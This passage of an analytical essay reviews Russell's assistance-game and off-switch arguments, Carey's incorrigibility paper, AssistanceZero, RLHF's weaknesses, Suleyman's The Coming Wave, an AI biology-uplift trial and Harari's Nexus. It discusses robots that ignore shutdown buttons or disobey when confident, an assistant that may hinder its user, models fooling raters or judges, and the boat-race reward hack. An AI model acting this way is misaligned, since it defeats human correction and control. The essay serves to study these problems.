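How fallible would she have to be before Robbie stopped asking? The following calculation is the present author's arithmetic, not Russell's. Suppose Harriet makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, however much is at stake. She then turns down some hotels she would have liked and accepts some she will dislike, which cost her 20 on average. Asking is worth

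(1 − *e*) × 0.6 × 30 − *e* × 0.4 × 20 = 18 − 26*e*

This falls below 10 only when *e* is more than about 31%, so Robbie would do better to ask even if Harriet were wrong nearly a third of the time.

But the margin shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. Neth considers a case where Robbie estimates that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, so there is only a one in ten chance that Harriet will dislike it.

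| What Robbie thinks the hotel is worth | Value of booking at once | Value of asking a user who never errs | Error rate above which booking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | About 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | About 1.2% |
| 10 to 30 | 20 | 20 | 0% |

An error rate above 1.2% is plausible because, as Neth points out, Robbie might mishear Harriet, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Neth also raises a theoretical objection. In 1967 I. J. Good, who also described the intelligence explosion, proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The case for asking resembles this theorem, but the theorem applies only to someone who maximizes expected utility and is certain to update beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a machine that gave extra weight to the worst case could rationally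 avoid information that might mislead it.

These objections matter because Russell wants "provably beneficial" machines, and a proof holds only if its assumptions are true. They don't make a fixed objective look safer, since a robot that is certain of its objective will wait for a person's decision only if that person never makes mistakes.

Assuming a constant error rate is also somewhat unfair to people, who are more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a version of the noisy-rationality formula. If β is 10, Harriet accepts a hotel worth −5 to her about 38% of the time, but one worth −40 only about 2%. With the same β and Russell's original range, asking her is still worth about 16.5 (again the present author's arithmetic).

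In some cases the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler travelling alone to preschool. The car is confident about what to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving. This reasoning is sensible for the car but worrying for superintelligence, because a sufficiently confident and clever machine might treat every adult like the toddler.

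### If the robot has the wrong idea

To study obedience, Milli and colleagues compared a robot that follows every order with one that estimates what the person wants and acts on that estimate. If people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, the second robot can do better when its model of them is accurate, but only by sometimes disobeying. The researchers call this gain the "autonomy advantage" and warn that it can turn into "rebellion regret" if the model is wrong.

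A robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys too little, while one whose model includes irrelevant extras obeys more. Suppose Robbie assumes that people like either as much sugar as possible or none. Harriet asks for one spoonful when she could have had two. No preference Robbie has considered would make this her best choice, so Robbie treats it as a mistake and brings her two spoonfuls or none. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should give robots richer models than they seem to need and make them err on the side of obedience.

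*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), written with support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows how much harm the wrong model can do. In the paper's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. There is a 10% chance that the robot's code contains a sign error, which makes a loss of 50 look like a gain of 54. In one case in twenty, the code is faulty and the risky action is disastrous. The robot then takes the risky action whatever the person orders, and a shutdown button doesn't help, because the robot calculates that shutting down would be worse. Those cases alone reduce the average result by 2.5, more than the person can gain in all the others.

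If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the button, the person can get an average of 0.9. But this fails too if the robot can find a route that avoids the button. Carey also tries giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would expect to get by carrying on. Small incentives then determine its behaviour. If avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward, it allows the shutdown, but if it can use the button's parts for something else, it doesn't.

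Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related objection, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that keeps learning what people want will eventually have little left to learn. It will then act on its best estimate, much as if somebody had given it a fixed objective, and will no longer have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

Shah thinks both objections matter only if the robot's beliefs are wrong. By the time a well-designed robot had nothing left to learn, it would know that people don't want to die. He agrees that a mistaken robot would probably ignore the button. Carey has the stronger argument about the button, because people fit an emergency switch in case everything else has failed, including the robot's beliefs about them. Engineers could still build an uncertain robot and give it a hard-coded switch.

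Russell answers that a machine should never give any possible preference a probability of zero. Shah describes a scheme in which the machine starts with simple hypotheses and adds more complicated ones when the simple ones explain people's behaviour badly. Alexander uses an example from the book to show why this is hard. A robot gets excellent evidence that someone values paper clips at 80 cents, but that is true only at weekends, and on weekdays she values them at 12 cents. If the robot never considered that possibility, no amount of evidence will lead to it. If it considers every possibility, it learns only what she wanted at a particular time and place, such as 12.08 one January morning in her bedroom. Russell admits that there is "no working example" of a machine that solves this sort of problem.

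Shah also expects difficulties that Russell's framework leaves out. A system trained to satisfy human preferences may not learn that goal.

### Whose preferences, and which ones?

Russell knows that people don't act as his equations assume. Lee Sedol made moves that lost him games against AlphaGo, but a machine would be wrong to conclude that he wanted to lose. Most actions are also part of larger plans, so someone writing a report hasn't just compared it with everything else she could do, such as becoming a firefighter. Russell therefore wants psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers to work out how preferences produce behaviour, including mistakes.

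A machine can't work out what people want from their behaviour alone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, which shows that someone who always pursues what she wants could behave identically to someone who wants the opposite and always acts against her own wants. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the right one, so the machine needs some assumptions about people before it starts.

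Preferences also change. Russell asks whether a machine should serve what people want now or what they will want later, and whether the self that lives through an experience counts for more than the one that remembers it. One possible answer is for the machine to learn what people think about the changes themselves. Someone might welcome acquiring a taste for opera through practice but object to acquiring it through hypnosis. Changing preferences matter for the off-switch argument too. Neth worries that a robot told to satisfy preferences would have a reason to make them easier to satisfy, which Russell suspects social media algorithms of doing.

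Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are the right target. People often construct preferences from reasons and values when they face a choice, and they may have no common scale for weighing those values. Suppose Harriet has to choose between a job abroad and staying near her sick father. She may have no such scale for comparing the two, and a robot that inferred one from her decision would be inventing it. A utility function also doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have each AI system follow standards that suit its role, as a good assistant does, and have the people affected agree on those standards.

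Russell rejects a "loyal" robot that serves only its owner, because it could harm other people for the owner's benefit. If its owner, Harriet, was going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, the robot might arrange for Ivan to be even later. He thinks laws wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because a superintelligent machine would find the loopholes. A robot that counted everyone's welfare equally would instead neglect its owner. It would leave Harriet's washing-up and go to help people in Somalia, who need it more, so nobody would buy one.

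In his Overcoming Bias post *Russell's Human Compatible*, Robin Hanson objects to Russell's claim that society can't allow loyal AI. Shah partly agrees with Hanson. If only one person had a superintelligent assistant, Russell's fear would be reasonable, but if everyone had one, people might catch and punish antisocial behaviour much as they do today. Whether that would work depends on whether AI is better at breaking social rules or at enforcing them.

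Agreed standards for assistants wouldn't solve Russell's original problem. Somebody would have to write them down or teach them to a machine, and a clever machine could follow a badly written standard to a bad result as easily as a badly written objective. The uncertainty Russell proposes would still be useful, because a machine could be unsure what a good assistant ought to do, just as Robbie is unsure about hotels.

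### From toy problems to building houses

When *Human Compatible* came out, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds, usually with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, studied a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. Their assistant helps a user build a house in a world based on the video game Minecraft. The user can see a plan of the house, but the assistant has to infer it from what the user builds.

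They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which learned to do almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. Their own method extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. A neural network predicts the finished house and the user's next actions, and a search program uses these predictions to plan ahead. They trained it with a simulated user based partly on 18 recorded building sessions by five people.

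The simulated user placed or broke blocks 245 times when building alone, 179 times with the new assistant, and 241 times with an assistant trained only to imitate an expert human helper. The new assistant built about a quarter of the house. Real people rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the others.

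Laidlaw and colleagues also came across a small version of the problem Russell wants to avoid. To try to make PPO work, they rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They note that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might have a reason to stop the user from building so that it could do more of the work itself.

A Minecraft house is an easy case in some ways. The researchers knew exactly how to score a house once they had the plan, and a misplaced block does no lasting harm. The experiment shows that a machine can cope with an enormous number of possible goals, but it doesn't address Carey's worry about a mistake in the scoring.

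In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can make a robot impossible to correct even in a very simple game. A person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from four blocks, and have already stacked two. The next block can go on top or at the side for the L-shape, but must go at the side for the other shape. Suppose the person wants the other shape, but the robot starts out 75% confident that she wants the L. She puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that someone building an L would do this half the time, so its confidence that she wants the other shape rises only from 25% to 40%. It therefore finishes the L, and no other move by her would have prevented this.

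In their solution, each player reasons about the other. A person who wanted the L and knew that the robot was watching would put the block on top, which fits only the L. If the person puts the block at the side instead, the robot can infer that they want the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough in a special class of games, but finding the best strategy for an assistance game remains intractable in general.

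Russell also co-wrote *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which studies a person and an assistant who play the same game many times. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms proven to eventually bring the pair's average score to at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

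The guarantee has conditions that fit people poorly. Both the person and the assistant have to follow learning algorithms. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the game begins, so the assistant cannot influence them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning without this condition. An assistant that people talked to every day would probably violate it by influencing their preferences.

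### How this differs from training a chatbot

Companies don't use assistance games to train chatbots. After the first stage, text prediction, they usually train the model to imitate good answers and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This follows Russell's third principle to some extent, since human judgements are the evidence of what people want. But the company then trains the language model to maximize the predicted score, as in what Russell calls the standard model.

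Laidlaw and colleagues list the drawbacks of training a model on human ratings. Raters can be fooled, so the training may reward an answer that only looks helpful. They usually compare single replies, which discourages the model from asking a question now to give a better answer later. The method also doesn't require the model to stay uncertain about what the user wants. In an assistance game, the score depends on the user's real goal, so misleading the user doesn't help, and a good question can be worth the delay.

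Their comparison doesn't prove that assistance games work better than RLHF, because the imitator in their Minecraft study had gone through only the stage before human feedback. They left out full RLHF because raters could hardly say whether a single step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

Russell expects commercial pressure to favour his approach, because people will pay for an assistant that learns how they like their meetings arranged. Companies have found customers for AI assistants, but mainly for ones built with the methods he wants to replace.

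Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how to apply assistance games to language models. One model would play a user with a task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the judge could be a set of tests that the simulated user couldn't see, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed. But the assistant would be trained to earn the judge's reward, so one that learned to fool the judge would do as well as one that helped the user.

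## Cheap, spreading technology that cannot be contained

An AI that did exactly what its owner wanted would solve much of Russell's problem, but it could make Suleyman's worse, because some owners want to hurt people. *The Coming Wave* is mostly about what happens when millions of people can afford such tools. In *How the AI Revolution Will Reshape the World*, Suleyman predicted "the greatest redistribution of power in history".

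Suleyman and Bhaskar write that in the past only governments and a rich elite could build the most powerful technologies, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants. They expect AI and synthetic biology to be within reach of "billionaires and street hustlers" alike. This is truer of using AI than of building it. Only a few companies can afford the computing power to train one of the best models, but anyone can then use the model for a small fee.

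### Four features

Suleyman thinks four features make this wave harder to contain than earlier ones: asymmetric effects, very fast development ("hyper-evolution"), many uses ("omni-use") and growing autonomy.

Asymmetry means that a small group can have effects far out of proportion to its size and budget. The Coming Wave illustrates this with the Russian advance on Kyiv in February 2022. A group of Ukrainian drone hobbyists, software engineers and soldiers fitted drones with small explosives, destroyed some vehicles and a supply base, and helped stop a huge armoured column. The book also mentions the $3 million missiles that the United States and Israel have fired at cheap drones.

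The Kyiv story overstates the drones' role. In a 2022 report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi and colleagues attributed the city's defence mainly to massed fire from two artillery brigades. The hobbyists were also fighting for their government, and in 2024 Ukraine made drone warfare a separate branch of its armed forces. Cheap weapons helped a weaker state survive an attack by a stronger one, but this doesn't show that individuals can overpower states.

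As evidence of hyper-evolution, Suleyman and Bhaskar cite the steep fall in the cost of reading DNA and the growth of AI models from hundreds of millions to trillions of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Suleyman expects the next forty years to change the physical world as quickly as the last forty changed computing. But the cost of writing DNA has fallen much more slowly than the cost of reading it, and faster computers don't make living cells grow faster. His forecast is therefore much more likely to hold for software than for biology.

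The example of omni-use is Gato, a DeepMind system from 2022 that could perform about 600 tasks, from playing Atari games to stacking blocks with a robot arm. It did many of them badly, but newer models are much more convincing examples. Governments can restrict a missile without losing much else, but a model that helps a chemist design a medicine may also help her design a poison, so restricting the model means losing the medicine too.

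Autonomy means that systems act without a person approving each step. Developers still set the objectives, but the systems find their own strategies, as DeepMind's Atari program did in Breakout. Suleyman adds that nobody fully understands how these systems reach their decisions, and that an AI able to improve itself might one day surpass people and ignore human values. This part of his argument is the closest to Tegmark's and Russell's. The other three features would be dangerous even if every machine followed its instructions.

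### Incentives that keep the wave moving

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that the technology is also hard to contain because people have strong reasons to build it. States want prestige and fear falling behind. Scientists advance their careers by publishing, so their methods soon become public. Investors expect enormous profits, and one forecast in the book is that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. People also need new technology to deal with climate change and food shortages. The last incentive is ego, the wish of scientists and engineers to be first and to be famous, which Suleyman thinks observers underrate. He compares technology to "one big slime mold" that rolls forward through billions of small, uncoordinated contributions.

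His account of national rivalry leaves some room for hope. He says each country races because it assumes its rivals already are, which makes the assumption true. Suppose two countries each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will race with probability *p* can expect 3(1 − *p*) from holding back and 2 − *p* from racing, so it does better by holding back whenever *p* is below one half. Inspections that made each side confident the other was holding back could therefore end the race.

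If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, each country would do better by racing whatever it expected the other to do, so reassurance wouldn't help without penalties for racing. Suleyman's description fits the case where racing alone is worth 2, but his conclusion that no state can risk limiting the technology fits the case where it is worth 4.

The incentives also conflict, because profit and rivalry encourage secrecy, which works against open research. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. But the Chinese company DeepSeek let anyone download its R1 model in January 2025, and a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Companies can slow the spread of AI when it suits them, but a single capable developer with different interests can undo this.

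### What the wave does to states

Suleyman and Bhaskar describe the modern state as a bargain. Citizens let it keep a monopoly on force, and in return they expect order, public services, and the benefits of new technology without too much of the harm. Threats to this bargain include new kinds of violence, misinformation, laboratory accidents and mass unemployment. Suleyman calls them "fragility amplifiers" because they strike states that are already in trouble.

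In the WannaCry attack of May 2017, a program that locked computers for ransom spread around the world within hours. English hospitals turned patients away, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A security researcher stopped the attack by registering a web address he had found in the program's code. A more capable program might repair such a weakness by itself.

WannaCry is an awkward example of power passing from states to individuals, because the attackers used a tool developed by the US National Security Agency, and the British and American governments blamed North Korea for the attack. States are still among the most dangerous users of new weapons because they have the most money and staff.

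Individuals can already make synthetic media, such as faked recordings of real people. In January 2024 a political consultant used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage New Hampshire Democrats from voting in a primary. Biden won the primary anyway, and regulators fined the consultant $6 million. Ordinary government processes worked in this case, although one clumsy fake doesn't show how a state would cope with thousands of good ones.

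Suleyman began warning about jobs a few years after he co-founded DeepMind. He told a dozen technology leaders on the American West Coast that AI would replace "intellectual manual labor", and ended with a picture from *The Simpsons* of townspeople carrying clubs and torches. They answered that there was no sign of this in the economic statistics and that AI would create new demand and new jobs. Suleyman replies that AI might be able to do most of the new jobs as well. Job loss matters to his argument because a government with less tax revenue and angrier voters would be worse at dealing with other problems, though even if he is right, job loss itself would not be a catastrophe in the way a pandemic is.

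Suleyman expects power to become more concentrated and more dispersed at once. The same tools would help very large companies and authoritarian governments, as well as small groups that want to live outside existing institutions. Elected governments would have to control all of them while their own authority weakened.

### Three bad options

Suleyman's dilemma follows from these claims. He argues that open access eventually leads to catastrophe, and that control tight enough to prevent catastrophe leads to a surveillance state. Giving up new technology leads to stagnation, which he thinks makes societies unstable and unable to solve their problems.

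Some arithmetic shows why he worries so much about cheapness. Suppose *N* people are able to carry out a devastating attack and each has a probability *q* of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attack that year is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

The table assumes that *q* is one in a million.

| People able to attack | Chance of an attack within a year | Chance within ten years |
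|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The risk in this example grows because more people can act on a very rare wish, not because anyone becomes more violent. Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). If some technology made it easy for individuals to cause mass destruction, he wrote, civilization might need extremely effective policing to survive. He imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. He didn't claim that such a destructive technology already exists.

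But governments have choices between watching everyone and watching nobody, such as controlling the things an attacker needs. Nuclear inspectors track uranium rather than everybody who has studied physics, and many companies that sell made-to-order DNA check both the order and the customer. Societies can also reduce the harm an attack does, with faster vaccines or better-protected computers. Defenders sometimes have years to prepare. Suleyman warns that one quantum computer could break the world's encryption, but in 2024 the US standards agency published new encryption methods designed to resist such machines, before anyone had built one that powerful.

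Partial measures like these can greatly reduce the risk without eliminating it. If a million people could attack and controls stopped nine out of ten attempts, the yearly risk of a successful attack in the example would fall from 63% to 9.5%. Over ten years, the risk would still be 63%. If society could recover from each attack, the controls would be a large improvement. If a single attack would end civilization, they would only delay that outcome, and Suleyman's choice between catastrophe and surveillance would look much more realistic.

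A surveillance state does not guarantee safety either. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government watched its citizens closely, but nobody outside could inspect the laboratory, and officials blamed contaminated meat. A state with that much control can prevent some private attacks, but it can also cause disasters itself and conceal them.

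The stagnation option is the weakest of the three. A society that gives up technological progress altogether may stagnate, though Tokugawa Japan lasted for more than two centuries with strict limits on foreign inventions. But hardly anyone proposes giving up all progress, and a society can halt one line of research while continuing the rest. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and colleagues warned in *Science* against making "mirror" bacteria, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, because people and other organisms might have little defence against them. Some of the scientists had worked towards making such bacteria themselves. Stopping would end that work, but it wouldn't cause economic decline.

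Suleyman partly accepts that there is a middle way, a "narrow path" between openness and closure. He argues that this path gets narrower as technology becomes cheaper and more powerful. That is plausible when attacks get easier more quickly than defences improve, but *The Coming Wave* doesn't show that this always happens. Cheaper technology can also give defenders better tools.

### "Not possible" and "must be possible"

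Suleyman and Bhaskar end the first chapter by saying that containment is not possible "on the face of it", yet must be. Much of the text supports reading this as a claim that containment isn't possible with present institutions and incentives, so people must change them, rather than as a literal demand for the impossible. Suleyman writes that containment appears impossible "from where we stand today" and that he wants nothing more than for somebody to prove him wrong.

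That removes the contradiction, but the need to contain technology doesn't show that it can be contained, just as a patient's need for a cure is no evidence that one exists. The word "must" explains why people should look for a way to contain technology, but whether they can find one depends on the ten steps he proposes at the end of the book.

Suleyman also uses "containment" in two ways. In the glossary it is an ability, but in the first chapter it is a set of technical, social and legal mechanisms for constraining technology. People have built many such mechanisms, but they may never be able to shut down any technology, anywhere, once it has spread. It is fair to call that ability "not possible" and reasonable to insist that the mechanisms "must be possible", but someone who switches between the two meanings may expect the mechanisms to provide the ability.

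### Two sceptical reviewers

In his Guardian review of *The Coming Wave*, Scott Shapiro (2023), a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, doubts that the wave of new technology will arrive as soon as Suleyman predicts. He points to the earlier AI winters, and another one would give societies time to adapt. His caution was reasonable in 2023, but it has lost some of its force because progress has continued.

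Shapiro also thinks societies won't tolerate the worst abuses. In 2018 a scientist in China announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. A court sent him to prison for three years, and Shapiro knew of no similar case since. Shapiro also expected the EU's AI Act to prohibit some uses of facial recognition in public, and the final law does restrict it, with exceptions for the police.

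These examples show how law and public opinion restrain people who work openly. The scientist announced what he had done because he expected admiration, though by then the twins had been born and it was too late to intervene. Somebody planning a massacre would keep quiet, and the threat of punishment may not deter him. Shapiro therefore answers Suleyman's fears about reckless researchers better than his fears about murderers.

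Shapiro finds the remedies unconvincing. He asks why companies would spend a fifth of their research budgets on safety while rushing to sell products, and how anyone would enforce an international treaty against proliferation. He dislikes Suleyman's remark that preventing proliferation may mean "real censorship, possibly beyond national borders". He also notes that Suleyman opposes a moratorium and had just started another AI company. That is a reason to examine Suleyman's argument more carefully, but it isn't a flaw in it.

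Shapiro's last objection is about priorities, since climate change is already happening while Suleyman admits that the catastrophes he describes are unlikely. Shapiro jokes that if AI will solve the climate problem, as Suleyman hopes, it should be able to solve containment too, so people could wait and ask ChatGPT-5. But the two problems are different. AI might help engineers design a cheaper battery that people will buy for their own benefit. Containment requires rivals to accept limits that each would like to escape, and good advice doesn't remove that conflict. A low probability isn't a decisive objection, since people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. But the size of the probability matters, and Suleyman gives no figure.

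Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force reviewed *The Coming Wave* for Air University, the air force's centre for professional military education. He thinks the book overstates the threat from AI and synthetic biology, and he objects in particular that it neglects incremental adaptation. He finds surveillance states and companies as powerful as the old East India Company plausible, but thinks societies would adjust to the technology along the way and might reach a different outcome. He calls the book's ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of their cost and the bureaucracy they would need, but still considers them a useful start to a discussion.

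Suleyman anticipated much of this. In the first chapter he lists the objections that change is incremental, that societies cope well with crises and that past prophets of doom were wrong. His main reply is that people who raise them suffer from "pessimism aversion", a tendency to look away from frightening possibilities. He saw it in the seminar where the professor described a pathogen that could kill a billion people. The audience raised doubts, and then they and Suleyman went out for dinner.

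The reply explains why someone might dismiss a real danger, but people can also have good reasons for doubting a claim. The seminar audience suggested that such diseases might be hard to create and that there might be ways to secure the equipment. Those are factual claims, and Suleyman doesn't answer them by calling them griping. He does better when he points to the four features, which are reasons to think gradual adaptation may be too slow this time. Worley doesn't answer that point, because he never says how quickly societies would have to adapt.

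### Can AI turn a novice into a biologist?

The professor in Suleyman's story thought that anyone with graduate training in biology or "an enthusiasm for self-directed learning online" could make DNA at home. If AI makes the enthusiasts more capable, there could be far more potential attackers.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (LLM stands for large language model). They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory on separate tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic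 sequence. The staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and the scorers didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse, but with so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a substantial benefit either. The 95% confidence interval runs from a success rate about three quarters lower with AI to one 2.6 times as high. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work proved much harder than they or the experts they consulted had expected.

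The partial results favour AI slightly. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

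Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because beginners learn manual skills more easily by watching someone. Participants who had AI thought it had helped them less the longer they used it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and novices were unlikely to notice.

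This is evidence that, in 2025, a few weeks of enthusiastic work with AI were not enough to turn an ordinary person into a capable virologist. The researchers made the task easier by supplying a working laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But the trial may also understate the danger, because participants couldn't work outside the sessions, many never learned to use the models well, and AI has improved since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

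They also suggest that experts may gain more than novices, because experts can ask precise questions and recognize a wrong answer. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, from June 2026, supports this. It reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources, though the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A developer's judgement of its own product is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, and the two concern different models and different people, so comparing them can't show how much more an expert gains.

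In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to carry out biological attacks and failed, even though it had trained scientists and plenty of money. It then turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. AI that could correct the cult's mistakes might have made it far more dangerous. But there are far fewer such groups than people with an internet connection, and they need premises, equipment and staff that investigators can look for. As long as AI mainly helps groups like these, governments can concentrate on laboratories and suppliers, and have much less reason to watch everyone.

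## Machines as decision-makers in human information networks

In *Nexus*, Harari argues that computers are becoming active members of the networks that run banks, courts, armies and governments, and could come to dominate those networks without rebelling. He thinks people could lose control of their societies this way even if nearly everyone involved means well, whereas Suleyman's worst cases require someone who wants to kill.

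Harari argues that millions of strangers can cooperate because they believe the same stories, about a god or a nation, and because they keep records such as laws and property deeds. A book could only carry a story from one person to another, but a computer can turn down a loan application, write a sermon, or send an order that another computer carries out before any person has read it. Whoever controlled a society's stories and records has usually had power over it. Harari concludes that power will pass to computers as they take over creating and managing these stories and records, and that people won't be able to correct decisions they can't understand.

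In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with *Noema* magazine, Harari uses nuclear weapons to show why stories bring power. A brilliant physicist can't build a bomb alone. She needs miners, engineers and farmers, and only a shared ideology will get them all to work on it. So the people who understand physics usually take orders from people who understand ideology, such as communist officials in the Soviet Union or theologians in Iran.

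### Agents, aliens and lawyers

Harari calls AI an agent and every earlier technology a tool. The owner of a printing press decides what to print, and a government with an atom bomb decides where to drop it, but AI can make such choices itself. He likes to say that AI stands for "alien intelligence", because it processes information and reaches decisions in a fundamentally different way from people. AlphaGo's strange 37th move fits this description well, but chatbots fit it less well because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing and much of what they produce is familiar.

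An agent in this sense needn't be conscious. *Nexus* defines intelligence as the ability to attain goals and consciousness as the ability to have feelings such as pain and love. A computer could therefore refuse someone a mortgage or win her affection without feeling anything.

AI also doesn't need to be good at everything to gain power. Harari asks his interviewer to imagine the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States. Alone on the savannah, she would be weaker than any lion, but inside the American legal system she is more powerful than all the lions in the world because she knows how to use that system. He expects AI to gain power in the same way, as a bureaucrat rather than a Terminator, so he has little faith in off switches. An engineer can shut down one faulty program, but nobody can shut down all the world's hospitals, schools and armies at once, just as nobody could have shut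 down the Industrial Revolution.

Institutions can replace their software piece by piece, though. A bank that distrusts its lending program can go back to the old one without disrupting other banks. Harari's comparison works best for systems so interdependent that nobody can change one without breaking the rest.

It is also hard to tell whether a computer has made a decision or only given advice. Harari says he doesn't know which happened in Israel's war in Gaza, where the army used AI to find targets. He heard one account in which officers bombed more or less what the AI picked out, and another in which the AI pointed out buildings they would have missed and analysts then checked the evidence thoroughly. A person gives the order in both accounts, but if that person approves everything after a glance, the AI has in effect made the decision, even though the law may still hold the person responsible.

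*Nexus* discusses the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison in 2013 after seeing a computer's assessment that he was likely to reoffend. Loomis couldn't find out how the program, COMPAS, had reached its score because the company that made it treated its method as a trade secret. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did, so a court could have demanded a method that anyone could check. Some modern systems are too complicated for their developers to explain, but people may also put up with secrecy because they assume a computer's reasoning must be beyond them.

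### Ends and means

Harari treats alignment as a new case of an old problem in war and politics. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote that war is the continuation of policy by other means. It follows that an army can win every battle and still fail if the victories don't serve a sensible political aim. *Nexus* cites Napoleon, whose conquests helped clear the way for a united Germany that later defeated France, and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which removed Saddam Hussein but strengthened Iran.

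Computers can make the same mistake. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which they assumed it would earn by finishing the race. It found a lagoon where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players. A human player would probably have realized that hitting the same targets wasn't racing.

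So far this is Russell's King Midas problem, but Harari also doubts that anyone can state the right goal. A rule such as "don't kill people" depends on who counts as a person, and the Nazis denied that Jews were fully human. Adding up happiness and suffering doesn't settle the matter either, because there is no agreed unit for measuring them. During the Covid pandemic, for example, governments had to weigh the lives that lockdowns would save against the misery of hundreds of millions of isolated people. Harari thinks societies have usually taken their ultimate goals from myths, and he fears that computers could develop something similar among themselves, such as a scoring system for citizens that they all treat as real.

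He is right that philosophy offers no final goal that engineers could type in, but his military comparison suggests that they may not need one. Elected politicians control generals without giving them a perfect account of what the nation wants. They give limited orders, and change the orders or dismiss the general when things go badly. Similarly, engineers might settle for AI that accepts correction. This is hard for the reasons Carey and others gave in reply to Russell, but it doesn't require anyone to choose between Kant and the utilitarians first.

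### Democracies, dictators and the Silicon Curtain

In *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?* (2024), a *New York Times* essay adapted from *Nexus*, Harari writes that "democracy is a conversation". Citizens must be able to argue about what to do, and trust one another and their institutions enough to accept the result. Fortune reported that he told a United Nations meeting in 2023 that it was now possible "to create billions of fake people". If most voices in a political argument belong to bots that never tire and can befriend voters one at a time, people may give up on the argument. Harari fears they would then accept a strongman who promised to restore order.

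Harari sees dangers for dictators as well. In the twentieth century, central planners in Moscow had more information than they could process, and the Soviet economy suffered for it. AI improves with more data, so it might make central control efficient for the first time. He presents this as a hypothesis, but points out that the AI would still make mistakes and a dictatorship would have no good way to correct them.

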